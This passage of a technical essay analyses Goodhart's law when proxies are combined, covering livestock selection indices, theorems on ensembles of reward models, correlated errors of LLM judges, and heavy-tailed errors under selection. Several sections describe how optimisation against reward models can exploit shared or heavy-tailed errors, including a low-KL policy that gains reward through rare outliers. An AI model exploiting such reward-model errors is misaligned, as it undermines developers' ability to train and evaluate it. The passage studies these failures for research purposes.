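Breeders have the most practical experience with these weights. They call the weighted sum a selection index. *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* (Wellmann, 2023) describes it as the standard tool for combining information on different traits in livestock. The theory goes back to Smith, Hazel and Hazel's supervisor, Lush.

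The breeder's goal is the "aggregate genotype", the sum of an animal's true breeding values for the traits that matter, each multiplied by its economic weight. A true breeding value is what the animal's genes would contribute to a trait in its offspring. Breeders can't observe these values, so they combine estimates of them into the index that correlates best with the aggregate genotype, and breed from the animals whose index exceeds a threshold. In Wellmann's notation the index weights are P⁻¹Gv, where P is the covariance matrix of the estimates, G (a matrix here, not the goal) holds their covariances with the true values, and v lists the economic weights. Gv is therefore the same as Cov(M, G) above.

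An aggregate genotype usually contains several traits, but *GplusE*, a paper on crop breeding, also covers a case like the employer's, with only one target. If yield is that target, it gets an economic value of 1 and every other trait gets 0. The other traits can still receive weight in the index because they carry information about the genes for yield. The breeders' formula for expected gain is the positive-weights formula in different symbols. In *Selection index for genetic improvement of beef performance in Huaxi cattle*, the expected gain in a trait is its covariance with the index, divided by the index's standard deviation and multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the selected animals exceed the mean.

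Unlike most users of proxies, breeders can estimate how each measure covaries with genes they cannot see, because relatives share genes and the same plant variety can grow in several plots. The employer can calculate Σ from her score sheets, but not Cov(M, G), because she normally sees only her hires at work.

Even with this advantage, the theory has limits that match the exceptions to the normal result. The traditional index treats profit as a straight-line function of the traits near their current averages. This works while more of a trait is better, but Wellmann points out that egg weight in hens and milking speed in cows have an optimum in the middle, and that milk yield may approach its optimum in the foreseeable future. Once the averages reach their optima, the traditional index can achieve no further improvement. Earlier authors also assumed that genetic variances and covariances stay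 constant across generations, although selection and inbreeding change them. Breeders often restrict the permitted weights so that every trait moves in the desired direction, which suggests that they don't entirely trust the unrestricted optimum.

### Theorems on reward ensembles

Theorists of Goodhart's law have been slower to study combinations of proxies. In 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggested that aggregating metrics could be a key to alleviating the problem, through "natural variance reduction", but left this to future work. Two papers from 2026 contain theorems about combining proxies. In both, the proxies are AI systems that score a language model's answers, and an ensemble averages the scores from several of them.

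Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study best-of-n selection. They bound the regret, which is the difference in true quality between the best of the n answers and the one the ensemble picks. The winner has the highest average score, so if it is worse than the best answer, a larger error must make up the difference. The regret therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n answers. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected regret is at most

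2√(2v log n)

where v is the variance of the average error if it is normal, and otherwise a number at least as large. Nothing in the bound depends on how the goal is distributed. With k independent errors of equal size, v is proportional to 1/k, so ten scorers choosing among 100^10 answers have the same bound as one scorer choosing among 100. The bound itself is loose. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average regret never exceeded 12% of it.

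Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider optimisation with a KL penalty of weight β. Their Proposition 4 is about a single proxy. It compares the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the policy that is optimal for the proxy, at the same β. If both rewards are bounded, the average true reward under the two policies differs by at most

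C · SD(G) · √E[ξ²]

where the standard deviation and the mean squared error are those among the original model's answers, before optimisation.

Theorem 3 applies this to an average of k reward models. It assumes that the models are bounded and drawn independently from one distribution, for example by separate training runs, and that the distribution's mean equals the true reward for every prompt and answer. The expected gap between the ensemble's policy and the ideal one then shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The proof uses the same averaging argument. Squaring the average error gives products of different models' errors, which vanish in expectation because the models are independent and their errors average zero. This leaves a single model's mean squared error divided by k.

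The bound's usefulness depends on C, which is e^(2B/β)/β in the proof when rewards lie between −B and B. An alternative value, based on the original model's probability of an answer, is likely to be even larger for long answers. With B = 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises C from 7.4 to about 5 billion. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each member has a root-mean-square error of 0.5. At β = 1, ten members bring the bound down to about 0.6. The gap can never exceed 2, but at β = 0.1 it takes about 4 × 10^17 members to bring the bound below 2. The actual gap may well be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing under strong optimisation. The paper's experiments compare optimisation methods and do not test an ensemble.

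The requirement that the members be right on average is more restrictive than it looks. The ensemble's score then converges to the true reward by assumption, and the theorem adds that the policy's results converge too. The employer would have to choose interviewers at random from a population whose ratings of each applicant average out to her true quality. If interviewers in general like charm, averaging a thousand of their ratings will give a precise measurement of quality plus charm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which is fair for the assumption that rewards are bounded but not for this one. They list it among their limitations and leave systematic bias to future work.

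Separate training runs do not guarantee that errors cancel either. If every run uses the same human judgements, the average converges to whatever the training procedure typically learns from those judgements, including their mistakes. An appendix to the same paper describes one way this can happen. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, so they learn only the differences between scores. If the raters compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and short answers only with each other, a model can add the same bonus, of any size, to every step-by-step answer and still fit the data equally well. Averaging removes the bonus if some models favour step-by-step answers and others favour short ones by similar amounts, but not if training tends to push them all the same way.

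## The view that shared errors survive combining

Averaging removes only the part of the errors that differs from one proxy to the next, so any error the proxies share stays in the average, however many there are. On this view, how much an employer gains by adding more scores depends on the size of that shared error.

### The floor under the average error

Write each error as a common part plus a private part:

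ξi = c + ui

For the employer, c is charm and ui is the private noise of score i. Suppose that these parts are independent of one another, that every error has variance σ², and that the common part makes up a share r of it. Then c has variance rσ² and each private part has variance (1 − r)σ². The share r is also the correlation between any two errors, since c is all they have in common. Averaging k proxies leaves c as it was and divides the private variance by k, so

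Var(average error) = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

As k grows, the private term shrinks towards zero and the variance falls towards rσ², but never below it, however many proxies are combined. The formula still holds if the correlations differ from pair to pair, as long as r is their average.

The table shows what this does to proxies that each correlate 0.3 with the goal.

| Number of proxies averaged | Correlation with the goal, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
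|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

If all the variables are normally distributed, selecting still raises the average goal, as it does with any positive weights. But with an error correlation of r = 0.5, the top 1% by ten proxies average only 1.04 on the goal, compared with 1.88 when the errors are independent. Even with r = 0.1, the correlation between the combined proxies and the goal can't exceed 0.71 however many proxies we combine, a level that ten proxies with independent errors would reach.

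Dividing σ² by the variance of the average error gives the number of independent proxies that the average is worth:

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The equivalent number of independent measures can never exceed 1/r. Charm accounts for half the error variance in a reference, so r is 1/2, and even an unlimited number of references is only as informative as two independent scores. The employer would do just as well with one reference and one test. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such bounds for estimates with jointly normal errors and concluded that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

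### How much error real panels share

The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge cites research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If their errors are also correlated at 0.6, combining forecasts from any number of managers is no more accurate than combining 1.7 independent forecasts.

Researchers have better measurements of shared errors for language models that act as judges. Developers often ask several models to assess the same answer and then take a majority vote. When researchers know the right verdict, they can mark each judge right or wrong on every item and calculate how strongly the judges' mistakes correlate.

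Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same ability. Item difficulty explains little of this, because Kohli's simulation of independent judges already allowed for it.

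More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, even though the models come from different companies, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. But they were right far more often. On 400 pairs that both panels judged, their majority vote was correct 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges. The effective number of judges measures a panel relative to its own members, so it is a poor guide to choosing between panels whose members differ in ability. The important term in the variance formula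 is rσ², so a small σ² can make up for a large r.

Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges that differed only in their random seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge added only 0.11 to the panel's effective number. This suggests that repeating the same training run with a new seed does not produce independent errors.

Some panels of models share very few errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Four of these six were genuine shared mistakes, each from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned, such as a modelling assumption in a chemistry problem. Voting cannot catch such a mistake because all the models give the same wrong answer.

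People sometimes attribute more to correlated errors than those errors cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which hurts a vote. But a plain vote also counts every model equally, and that alone could bring the panel's score below that of its best member.

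These studies measure several judges directly rather than inferring their results from a single proxy. However, they use fixed sets of items and don't search for answers that would fool the whole panel. Such a search could find answers on which the judges' errors are more closely related than usual.

An average correlation can also be misleading when the shared error is concentrated in part of the panel. Hossain and colleagues simulated a case in which a small group of judges failed together while the others did not, and found that the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

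### When one proxy carries more of the shared error

Suppose the interview correlates 0.5 with quality, the references correlate only 0.2 with quality, and the two measures correlate 0.8 with each other. If the errors are independent of quality, the two errors must correlate at 0.82. Charm would produce this pattern if it affected both measures, and references more than interviews.

With both scores in standard deviations, an employer who selects on the interview alone gains 0.50 standard deviations of quality for each standard deviation of selection. If she adds the references with equal weight, the sum has a covariance of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with quality and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.90, so her gain falls to 0.7/1.90 = 0.37. The top 1% by the sum average 0.98 on quality, compared with 1.33 for the top 1% by interview, so adding the references lowers the average quality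 of the people she hires.

The information isn't worthless. If the variables are jointly normal, the best prediction is

expected quality = 0.94 × interview − 0.56 × references

and it correlates 0.60 with quality. The negative weight is the correction for charm, as it was for the less extreme correlations earlier.

Suppose an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the interview and two above on the references. Her expected quality is 0.94 − 1.11 = −0.17, which is below average, even though both scores are good and both proxies correlate positively with quality. Her references alone would predict a quality of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But people with references that good usually score about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on the interview, and she scored only 1. The most likely explanation is that she is very charming, which accounts for her references, and that even with this advantage she interviewed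 only fairly well.

An employer who selects on positive weights will meet a few applicants like this, but they will not be typical. Among normal applicants, a group chosen by any positive weighting has an average reference score between 0.8 and 1.25 times its average interview score. The ratio is 1.25 if she looks only at references. Expected quality is negative only if the ratio exceeds 1.7.

Pressure on the easier measure can push it that far. Suppose a recruitment agency must supply people whose two scores add up to at least 3. If good interviewees are hard to find, the agency may look in professions where effusive references are customary, and fill its quota with people who score 1 on the interview and 2 on references. Applicants may also raise their own reference scores, since finding a more flattering referee takes one phone call and learning to interview better takes weeks of practice.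 An average applicant who reaches 1 and 2 in this way is still an average worker, or a slightly worse one if the practice took time away from her work. The figure of −0.17 doesn't apply to her, because it describes people who didn't try to raise their scores, but the employer still gains nothing from her total of 3.

### Shared error under search

Afrin and Shihab prove a regret bound for best-of-n selection. Under this bound, ten scorers with independent errors give the same guarantee when choosing among 100^10 answers as one scorer gives when choosing among 100. If the errors correlate at 0.5, ten scorers give that guarantee only up to about 4,300 answers, and no number of scorers extends it beyond 10,000.

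Afrin and Shihab model the score each AI scorer gives an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset and an error. The offset is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The error varies from answer to answer, so it can change which one scores highest.

They then treat the k errors for one answer as a vector and split it in two. One part points along (1, 1, …, 1) and equals the average error, repeated k times. The other part is what remains of each error after subtracting that average, and it always sums to zero. Averaging the scores keeps the first part and removes the second. Disagreement among the scorers, measured as the average squared distance of their scores from the mean score, has exactly the opposite property. If the offsets are the same for all scorers and each error is a common part plus a private part, then

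Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

Expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

Disagreement therefore contains no information about c. If ten scorers have a common variance of 1 and a private variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.09 and their average error has a variance of 1.01. Ten others with no common error and a private variance of 1.1 disagree eleven times as much, but their average error has a variance of only 0.11. A developer who chose the ensemble whose members agree more would get the less accurate one.

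More data on the scores won't fix this. If we add to the goal any quantity h that averages zero over the candidate answers, and subtract h from every error, the scores don't change. For the employer, h could be charm, and her score sheets would look the same whether charm was part of good work or a shared error. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors' structure.

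Their search guarantee concerns overstatement, the amount by which the winning answer's average score exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside the offset, its expected value is at most

√(2v log n)

where v, as in the regret bound, is the variance of the average error if everything is normal. The proof bounds the largest average error among the n answers. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is no more than the sum of the n separate exponentials. Each of these has an expected value of at most e^(λ²v/2), which is what it means for the errors to be sub-Gaussian. Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log n)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ = √(2 log n/v) makes this as small as possible.

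Suppose the employer averages ten references and hires the best of 100 applicants. In units of the goal's standard deviation, the bound on the overstatement is 3.9, and the actual overstatement is 2.5 if the goal and the errors are normally distributed. If the errors were independent, the bound would be 1.7 and the actual overstatement 0.7.

The guarantee holds only if the scores are on a common scale, the errors average zero over the candidate answers to each prompt, and the errors have light tails. A heavy-tailed shared error would break it even with a perfect estimate of the variance. The n answers need not be independent. Each new one may even depend on the scores of earlier ones, provided the errors still meet the same conditions given the search history. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can violate these conditions, because it moves the model towards answers for which the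 scorers are no longer calibrated.

The simulations use normal errors, so they test the algebra and the code but not whether real scorers behave this way. The largest average error reached at most 79% of its bound, and overstatement at most 56%. For independent normal errors, the bound on the largest error becomes exact as n grows, but the theory does not establish this for regret.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models. In one comparison, four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using these four models instead of one reduced overstatement on the best of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80, but regret fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. They treat these falls as descriptive because the archived results did not allow a paired comparison.

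In a second, more careful test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The researchers ran every possible panel drawn from five reward models and set aside 120 problems for the final results. On those problems, the average of all five models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using all five models was 2.8 percentage points better than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Weighting the models by their error covariances, or combining them in other ways, did not detectably improve the choice. Overstatement fell more clearly than quality rose, which fits the theory, but the test covered only one task, and only 3% of the language model's answers were correct.

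### Checking against a noisy yardstick

To estimate the shared error, the employer needs outside evidence of quality. She might subtract each hire's first performance review from the interview score and treat the difference as the interview's error. But reviews have errors too. If a hire gets a poor review because of an unlucky year, all her scores look too high, and the employer can't tell from this calculation whether charm inflated them.

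Afrin and Shihab show that if the yardstick's error is independent of the scorers' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to every estimated error variance and covariance. The estimated variance of the average error is therefore too high by τ², while the scorers' disagreement doesn't change. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a yardstick with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63. If the reviewer also likes charming people, part of charm's effect cancels when the yardstick is subtracted from the scores, and the shared error looks smaller than it is.

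This raises a doubt about the panel measurements, because wrong reference answers would make the judges' errors look more closely related. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 1% to 10% of their reference labels. The average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, so random labelling mistakes cannot explain much of the correlation. Systematic mistakes might, if the judges and the people who wrote the labels assess the same items differently.

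To remedy this, Afrin and Shihab use two yardsticks with independent errors. They calculate the scorers' errors against each yardstick and take the covariance between the two sets of errors, so that the yardsticks' own noise cancels out. In the same simulation, this gave 0.623. Finding two such yardsticks is harder. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They derived a two-yardstick guarantee for bounded scores, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

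### Errors from a shared sample

Suppose the employer now wants to improve her training programme. She tries 50 versions, each on 20 randomly chosen recruits, and checks whether the versions that raise test scores also raise the quality of work. Even if no version has any effect, some groups will by chance have abler recruits and do better on both measures. Test scores and work quality will therefore be correlated across the 50 versions, and she may conclude that programmes designed to raise test scores will improve the work.

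Online companies have the same problem when they choose proxies. They run randomised experiments on their customers, but the outcome they care about, which they call the north star, is often too slow or too noisy to decide a short experiment. So they look through past experiments for a faster metric whose estimated effects went along with the north star's. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studies this with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies from a single consumer platform. Because each experiment estimates both effects on the same customers,

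observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the sampling errors

where the covariances on the left and in the middle are taken across experiments. The last term comes from how the two metrics are related among individual customers. It shrinks as experiments get larger, but it does not shrink as a company runs more of them.

One can avoid the last term by randomly splitting each experiment's customers in half, then estimating the proxy's effect on one half and the north star's on the other. Different customers have independent sampling errors, so there is no term to subtract. Provenzano calculates the difference this makes when no experiment has any effect. If a company launches a change whenever the proxy rises significantly and measures the payoff on the same customers, the typical proxy appears to yield a gain of 0.83 standard errors in the north star, compared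 with practically zero on separate customers. In the real data, Provenzano ranked the proxies in the ordinary way on a random half of the experiments, compared the ranking with the payoffs in the other half, and repeated this for many random splits. The rank correlation averaged 0.56 when each decision and its payoff came from the same customers, and 0.25 when they came from different ones.

Provenzano finds that subtracting the shared sampling error before choosing a proxy can make the choice worse. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8, while their sampling-error covariances are 1.0 and 0.4. The observed values are then 2.0 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. Subtracting the sampling errors exactly leaves 1.0 and 0.8, which cuts A's lead to 0.2. The subtraction doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few experiments, so the company would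 need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably as before.

This happens only if the better proxies also tend to have larger shared errors. In Provenzano's data they do, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the sampling-error correlation and the split-half measure of true agreement. In simulations based on the same data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero, the uncorrected method ordered only 60% correctly, fewer than nearly all the corrections. With enough experiments, the corrections are more accurate than the uncorrected method regardless of the shared error.

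The evidence for this pattern comes from one platform, whose north star metric is unusually noisy. Most of the 69 proxies are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the estimated rank correlation is 0.50, and the true value could easily be zero. Other researchers expect the opposite pattern on some platforms. For example, clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases even though customers who click more usually buy more.

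Provenzano compares proxies but does not estimate the best weights for combining them. The same sampling error would affect those weights through each proxy's covariance with the goal. An employer who only wants to know which score is best can tolerate errors that don't change the ranking. If she wants to weight her scores, she also needs to know how much better one is than another, so she has more reason to split her sample, even though each half will give a noisier estimate.

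## The view that the tail of the error decides

Averaging and shared error both concern variance. A third view holds that variance matters less than how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, because an employer who hires only from the top of her list mostly gets candidates whose scores contain large errors. Even if two proxies have the same correlation with the goal and the same error variance, one can keep improving her hires as she becomes more selective while the other ends up no better than choosing at random.

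The theorems behind this view cover a single proxy, and most of them assume that its error is independent of the goal.

### One correlation, three outcomes

Suppose quality is normal with a variance of 1, and the interview's error is independent of it with a variance of 3, so the score correlates 0.5 with quality. The table gives the average quality of the people selected for three error distributions, each with that variance. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with an index of 3.

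| Share kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

With normal errors, stricter selection always raises average quality. With exponential errors, selecting more strictly than the top 10% gains the employer nothing further. With Student t errors, average quality at the top 10% is slightly higher than with normal errors, because a few huge errors supply much of the variance and the rest are small. But average quality peaks at 0.93, near the top 7%, and then falls back towards zero, the average of all applicants, as selection tightens.

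A short formula explains the whole table. If p(m) is the density of the proxy at the threshold m, then for a standard normal goal and any independent error with a density,

E[G | M ≥ m] = p(m)/P(M ≥ m)

The formula follows from integration by parts. The average of G over people above the threshold is the integral of g · φ(g) · P(ξ ≥ m − g), where φ is the normal density, divided by the share of people above the threshold. Since g · φ(g) is minus the derivative of φ(g), the integral equals p(m). Statisticians call the ratio on the right the hazard rate. It measures how fast the group shrinks as the employer raises the threshold. The rate keeps rising for a normal proxy, is constant for an exponential tail, and falls like α/m for a power law with tail index α.

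### How far people clear the bar

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start with a goal, a person's quality g, that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the threshold m is above 1, nobody can reach it on quality alone, and a person of quality g needs an error of at least m − g.

With exponential errors, everyone who clears the bar does so by the same average margin, whatever error they needed. This is the "memoryless" property of the exponential distribution. Scores within the selected group therefore carry no information about quality, and raising the bar further changes nothing. This is their Theorem 1. If the proxy correlates 0.9 with the goal, average quality reaches 0.86 when the employer keeps the top 14%, and it stays there however selective she becomes. (These figures use the correct variance of the goal, 1/12. The paper has a factor of √12 on the wrong side of its conversion, which affects the numbers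 but not the conclusion.)

With power-law errors, the average margin grows with the error needed. If the tail index is α, people who need an error of at least x exceed it by x/(α − 1) on average, so

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(α − 1)

which falls as quality rises. For example, let α be 2.5 and the bar 10. Someone of quality 0 needs an error of 10 and clears the bar by 6.7 on average, for a score of 16.7. Someone of quality 1 needs an error of only 9 and clears it by 6, for a score of 16. Better people are still more likely to clear the bar, but among those who do, the highest scorers tend to be the worse ones. The proxy and the goal are therefore negatively correlated within the group.

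By Theorem 3, if the employer keeps a small enough share q, the correlation is negative, and it shrinks towards zero in proportion to q^(1/α) as q falls further, because the errors spread out without limit while quality stays between 0 and 1. By Theorem 4, when the errors are very small and the bar is less extreme, the correlation is about −1/2 for a tail index near 3.

With normal errors, by contrast, the larger the error a person needs to clear the bar, the smaller the average margin by which they clear it. The better person needs a smaller error, so they clear the bar by more on average. The same is true of any error whose density has a concave logarithm. With such errors, each increase in the score raises the odds that it belongs to the better of two people, so expected quality never falls as the score rises. Unlike the limit theorems, this result holds at every level of selection.

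### When the goal has a power-law tail too

In some jobs a few people achieve hundreds of times more than the average, so the goal may have a power-law tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cover this case in their Theorem 5. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among top candidates tends to 1, because a huge score almost always comes from huge quality. If the error has the heavier tail, they find that the correlation becomes negative and then tends to zero.

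The second half of the theorem incorrectly states that the constant C in its formula for moderately heavier errors is always positive. C is negative when the goal's tail index exceeds the error's by less than 1, as with indices of 3.5 and 3, and the correlation then stays positive as it approaches zero.

The same dividing line applies to the average value of the goal. Let d be the difference between the tail indices. When the error has the heavier tail, the share of top scorers who owe their score to exceptional quality shrinks like m^(−d). But each of them has a quality of at least about m, so together they add about m^(1−d) to the group's average. If d is below 1, this contribution grows without limit as m rises, even though most of the group got in through error.

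| Tail indices | Average goal under extreme selection | Correlation among top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal's index smaller | Rises without limit | Tends to 1 |
| Error's index smaller, by less than 1 | Rises without limit | Tends to 0 from above |
| Error's index smaller, by more than 1 | Returns to the average of all candidates | Tends to 0 from below |

An employer in the middle row would make mostly ordinary hires but still do well from the rare exceptional ones. That might be fine for a venture capitalist but not for a hospital hiring surgeons.

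### How selective to be at a correlation of 0.9

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw an alarming practical conclusion from their results. They suggest that it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, they say, one should select at least the top 49% (the formula gives 48%). With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If this were generally true, almost no real selection procedure would be defensible.

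The formula comes from Theorem 4, which assumes a bounded, evenly spread goal, a power-law error and a correlation approaching 1. The practical rule also omits a factor that depends on the tail index. The paper's appendix implies the inverse of the factor printed in the theorem. For a tail index of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the corrected share is about 6%.

The appendix also has exact formulas for average quality in this case, and with the goal's variance corrected they give:

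| Share kept | Average quality (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

Average quality peaks near the top 10%. An employer who stopped at the top 49% would miss more than a third of the possible gain, and even the top 1% are slightly better on average than the top 49%.

For other distributions the rule is less accurate. In the paper's example with two power laws, the goal's tail index is 6 and the error's is 2.5, so the rule gives a minimum of 0.4% to keep, but the paper finds a harmful effect only at about one candidate in four million. If the error is rescaled to the variance the paper intended, average quality peaks at an even stricter cutoff, about one in seven trillion. At a correlation of 0.5 the rule gives 173%, which would rule out any selection, although the employer with Student t errors gains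 by selecting down to the top 7%.

Simulations of best-of-n selection by Kwa and colleagues suggest more realistic limits. The proxy had a correlation of about 0.89 with the goal in every case except one, where the error's variance was infinite. The simulations paired three heavy-tailed errors with two goals. In five of the six combinations, the goal rose at first and started to decline when n was between roughly 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With normal errors, the goal kept rising. With the infinite-variance error, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

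The warning is right that selection can do harm beyond some point when errors are heavy-tailed. But the correlation doesn't determine where that point is, or whether it exists.

### Why the correlation fades while the goal rises

One problem with the 49% rule is that it uses the correlation among top candidates to detect harm. This correlation tends to zero even with normal errors, where selection never does harm.

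In the normal example with a correlation of 0.5, an extra point of score raises expected quality by the same amount everywhere on the list, and the standard deviation of quality among people with the same score is 0.87, whatever that score is. But the scores bunch together as the employer becomes more selective. Their standard deviation is 2 among all applicants, 0.62 in the top 1% and 0.46 in the top 0.01%. Differences in score therefore explain a shrinking share of the variation in quality within the selected group, even though the group's average quality keeps rising.

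A selected group can also be very good when the correlation within it is zero, as in the exponential example, where average quality stays at 0.86. Even a negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that selection was a mistake. In the power-law example with ρ = 0.9, the correlation within the top 1% is negative, but their average quality is 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the whole pool.

An employer who raises the hiring bar slightly excludes the people who were just above it. This helps exactly when those people are worse than the average of everyone who cleared the old bar.

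### One large error explains a large score

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about selection by threshold that don't depend on particular families of distributions. The intuition comes from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a blog post that preceded the paper. Suppose the goal and the error both have densities proportional to e^(−|x|^c) and add up to 10. If c = 2, as in a normal distribution, a split into 5 and 5 gives an exponent of −50 and a split into 10 and 0 gives −100, so the even split is far more likely. If c = 1/2, the exponents are −4.5 and −3.2, so it is more likely that one of the two is large and the other ordinary. The switch happens at c = 1, the exponential case.

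When the goal and the error have the same heavy tail, a top score is equally likely to come from either. If the error's tail is modestly heavier, a top score is more likely to come from the error. In the post's main example, the error's density falls like e^(−2√x) and the goal's like e^(−x^0.8). Both are heavy-tailed, but as the score threshold increases, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to where it started.

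Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues states this generally. It assumes that the goal has a finite mean and is independent of the error, and that the error is subexponential. For two independent draws this means

P(ξ1 + ξ2 > x)/P(ξ > x) → 2

In other words, a very large sum is about as likely as a single draw that large, given two chances to get one. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Finally, the goal's tail must be lighter by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1

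t^p · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) → 0

Then E[G | M ≥ t] tends to E[G], the average without selection. For power laws, this condition requires the tail indices to differ by more than 1, which agrees with the corrected version of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result.

The proof divides the possible values of the goal into four ranges, using a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with the threshold t. Values below −h(t) were rare to begin with and need an even larger error than usual to pass the threshold. Values between −h(t) and h(t) keep their original proportions, because a heavy-tailed error is almost as likely to exceed t + h(t) as t − h(t). Values from h(t) to t − h(t) require the goal and the error to be large together, which is too rare to matter. Values above t − h(t) are extreme, and an extreme goal is much rarer than an extreme error. In the limit, only the values between −h(t) and h(t) affect the goal's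 average, so it returns to what it was without selection.

The theorem also partly answers a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For a bounded goal with a log-normal error, the goal rose, fell and rose again in their numerical calculations, though they doubted that the calculations were reliable. The theorem implies that any second rise must be temporary, because a log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail.

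Theorem 6 shows that the expected goal rises without limit as t grows if P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) tends to zero and the goal is independent of the error, has a finite mean and has no upper bound. For any quality level c, someone below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while someone above c + 1 needs only an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so the share of the selected group below c tends to zero. This holds however light the goal's own tail is.

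Exponential errors meet the conditions of neither theorem. Each extra unit of error size makes an error rarer by the same factor, so selection raises quality by a fixed amount, and stronger selection raises it no further. The middle column of the first table is therefore flat, even though the exponential distribution counts as light-tailed.

### A rare reward at almost no KL cost

The KL penalty that developers use when they train language models may not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and a KL divergence from the first arbitrarily close to zero.

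To construct it, choose a very large value t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. This adds at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(ξ > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as t grows.

Suppose P(ξ > t) = t^(−3) for t above 1. An error above a million then has a probability of 10^(−18). A policy that raises this probability to 10^(−5) increases the average error by 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.0003. For a normal error with the same standard deviation, the same increase in the average would require a KL divergence of at least 150. The new policy behaves like the old one 99,999 times in 100,000, and the remaining answer scores high enough to account for the whole increase in the average error.

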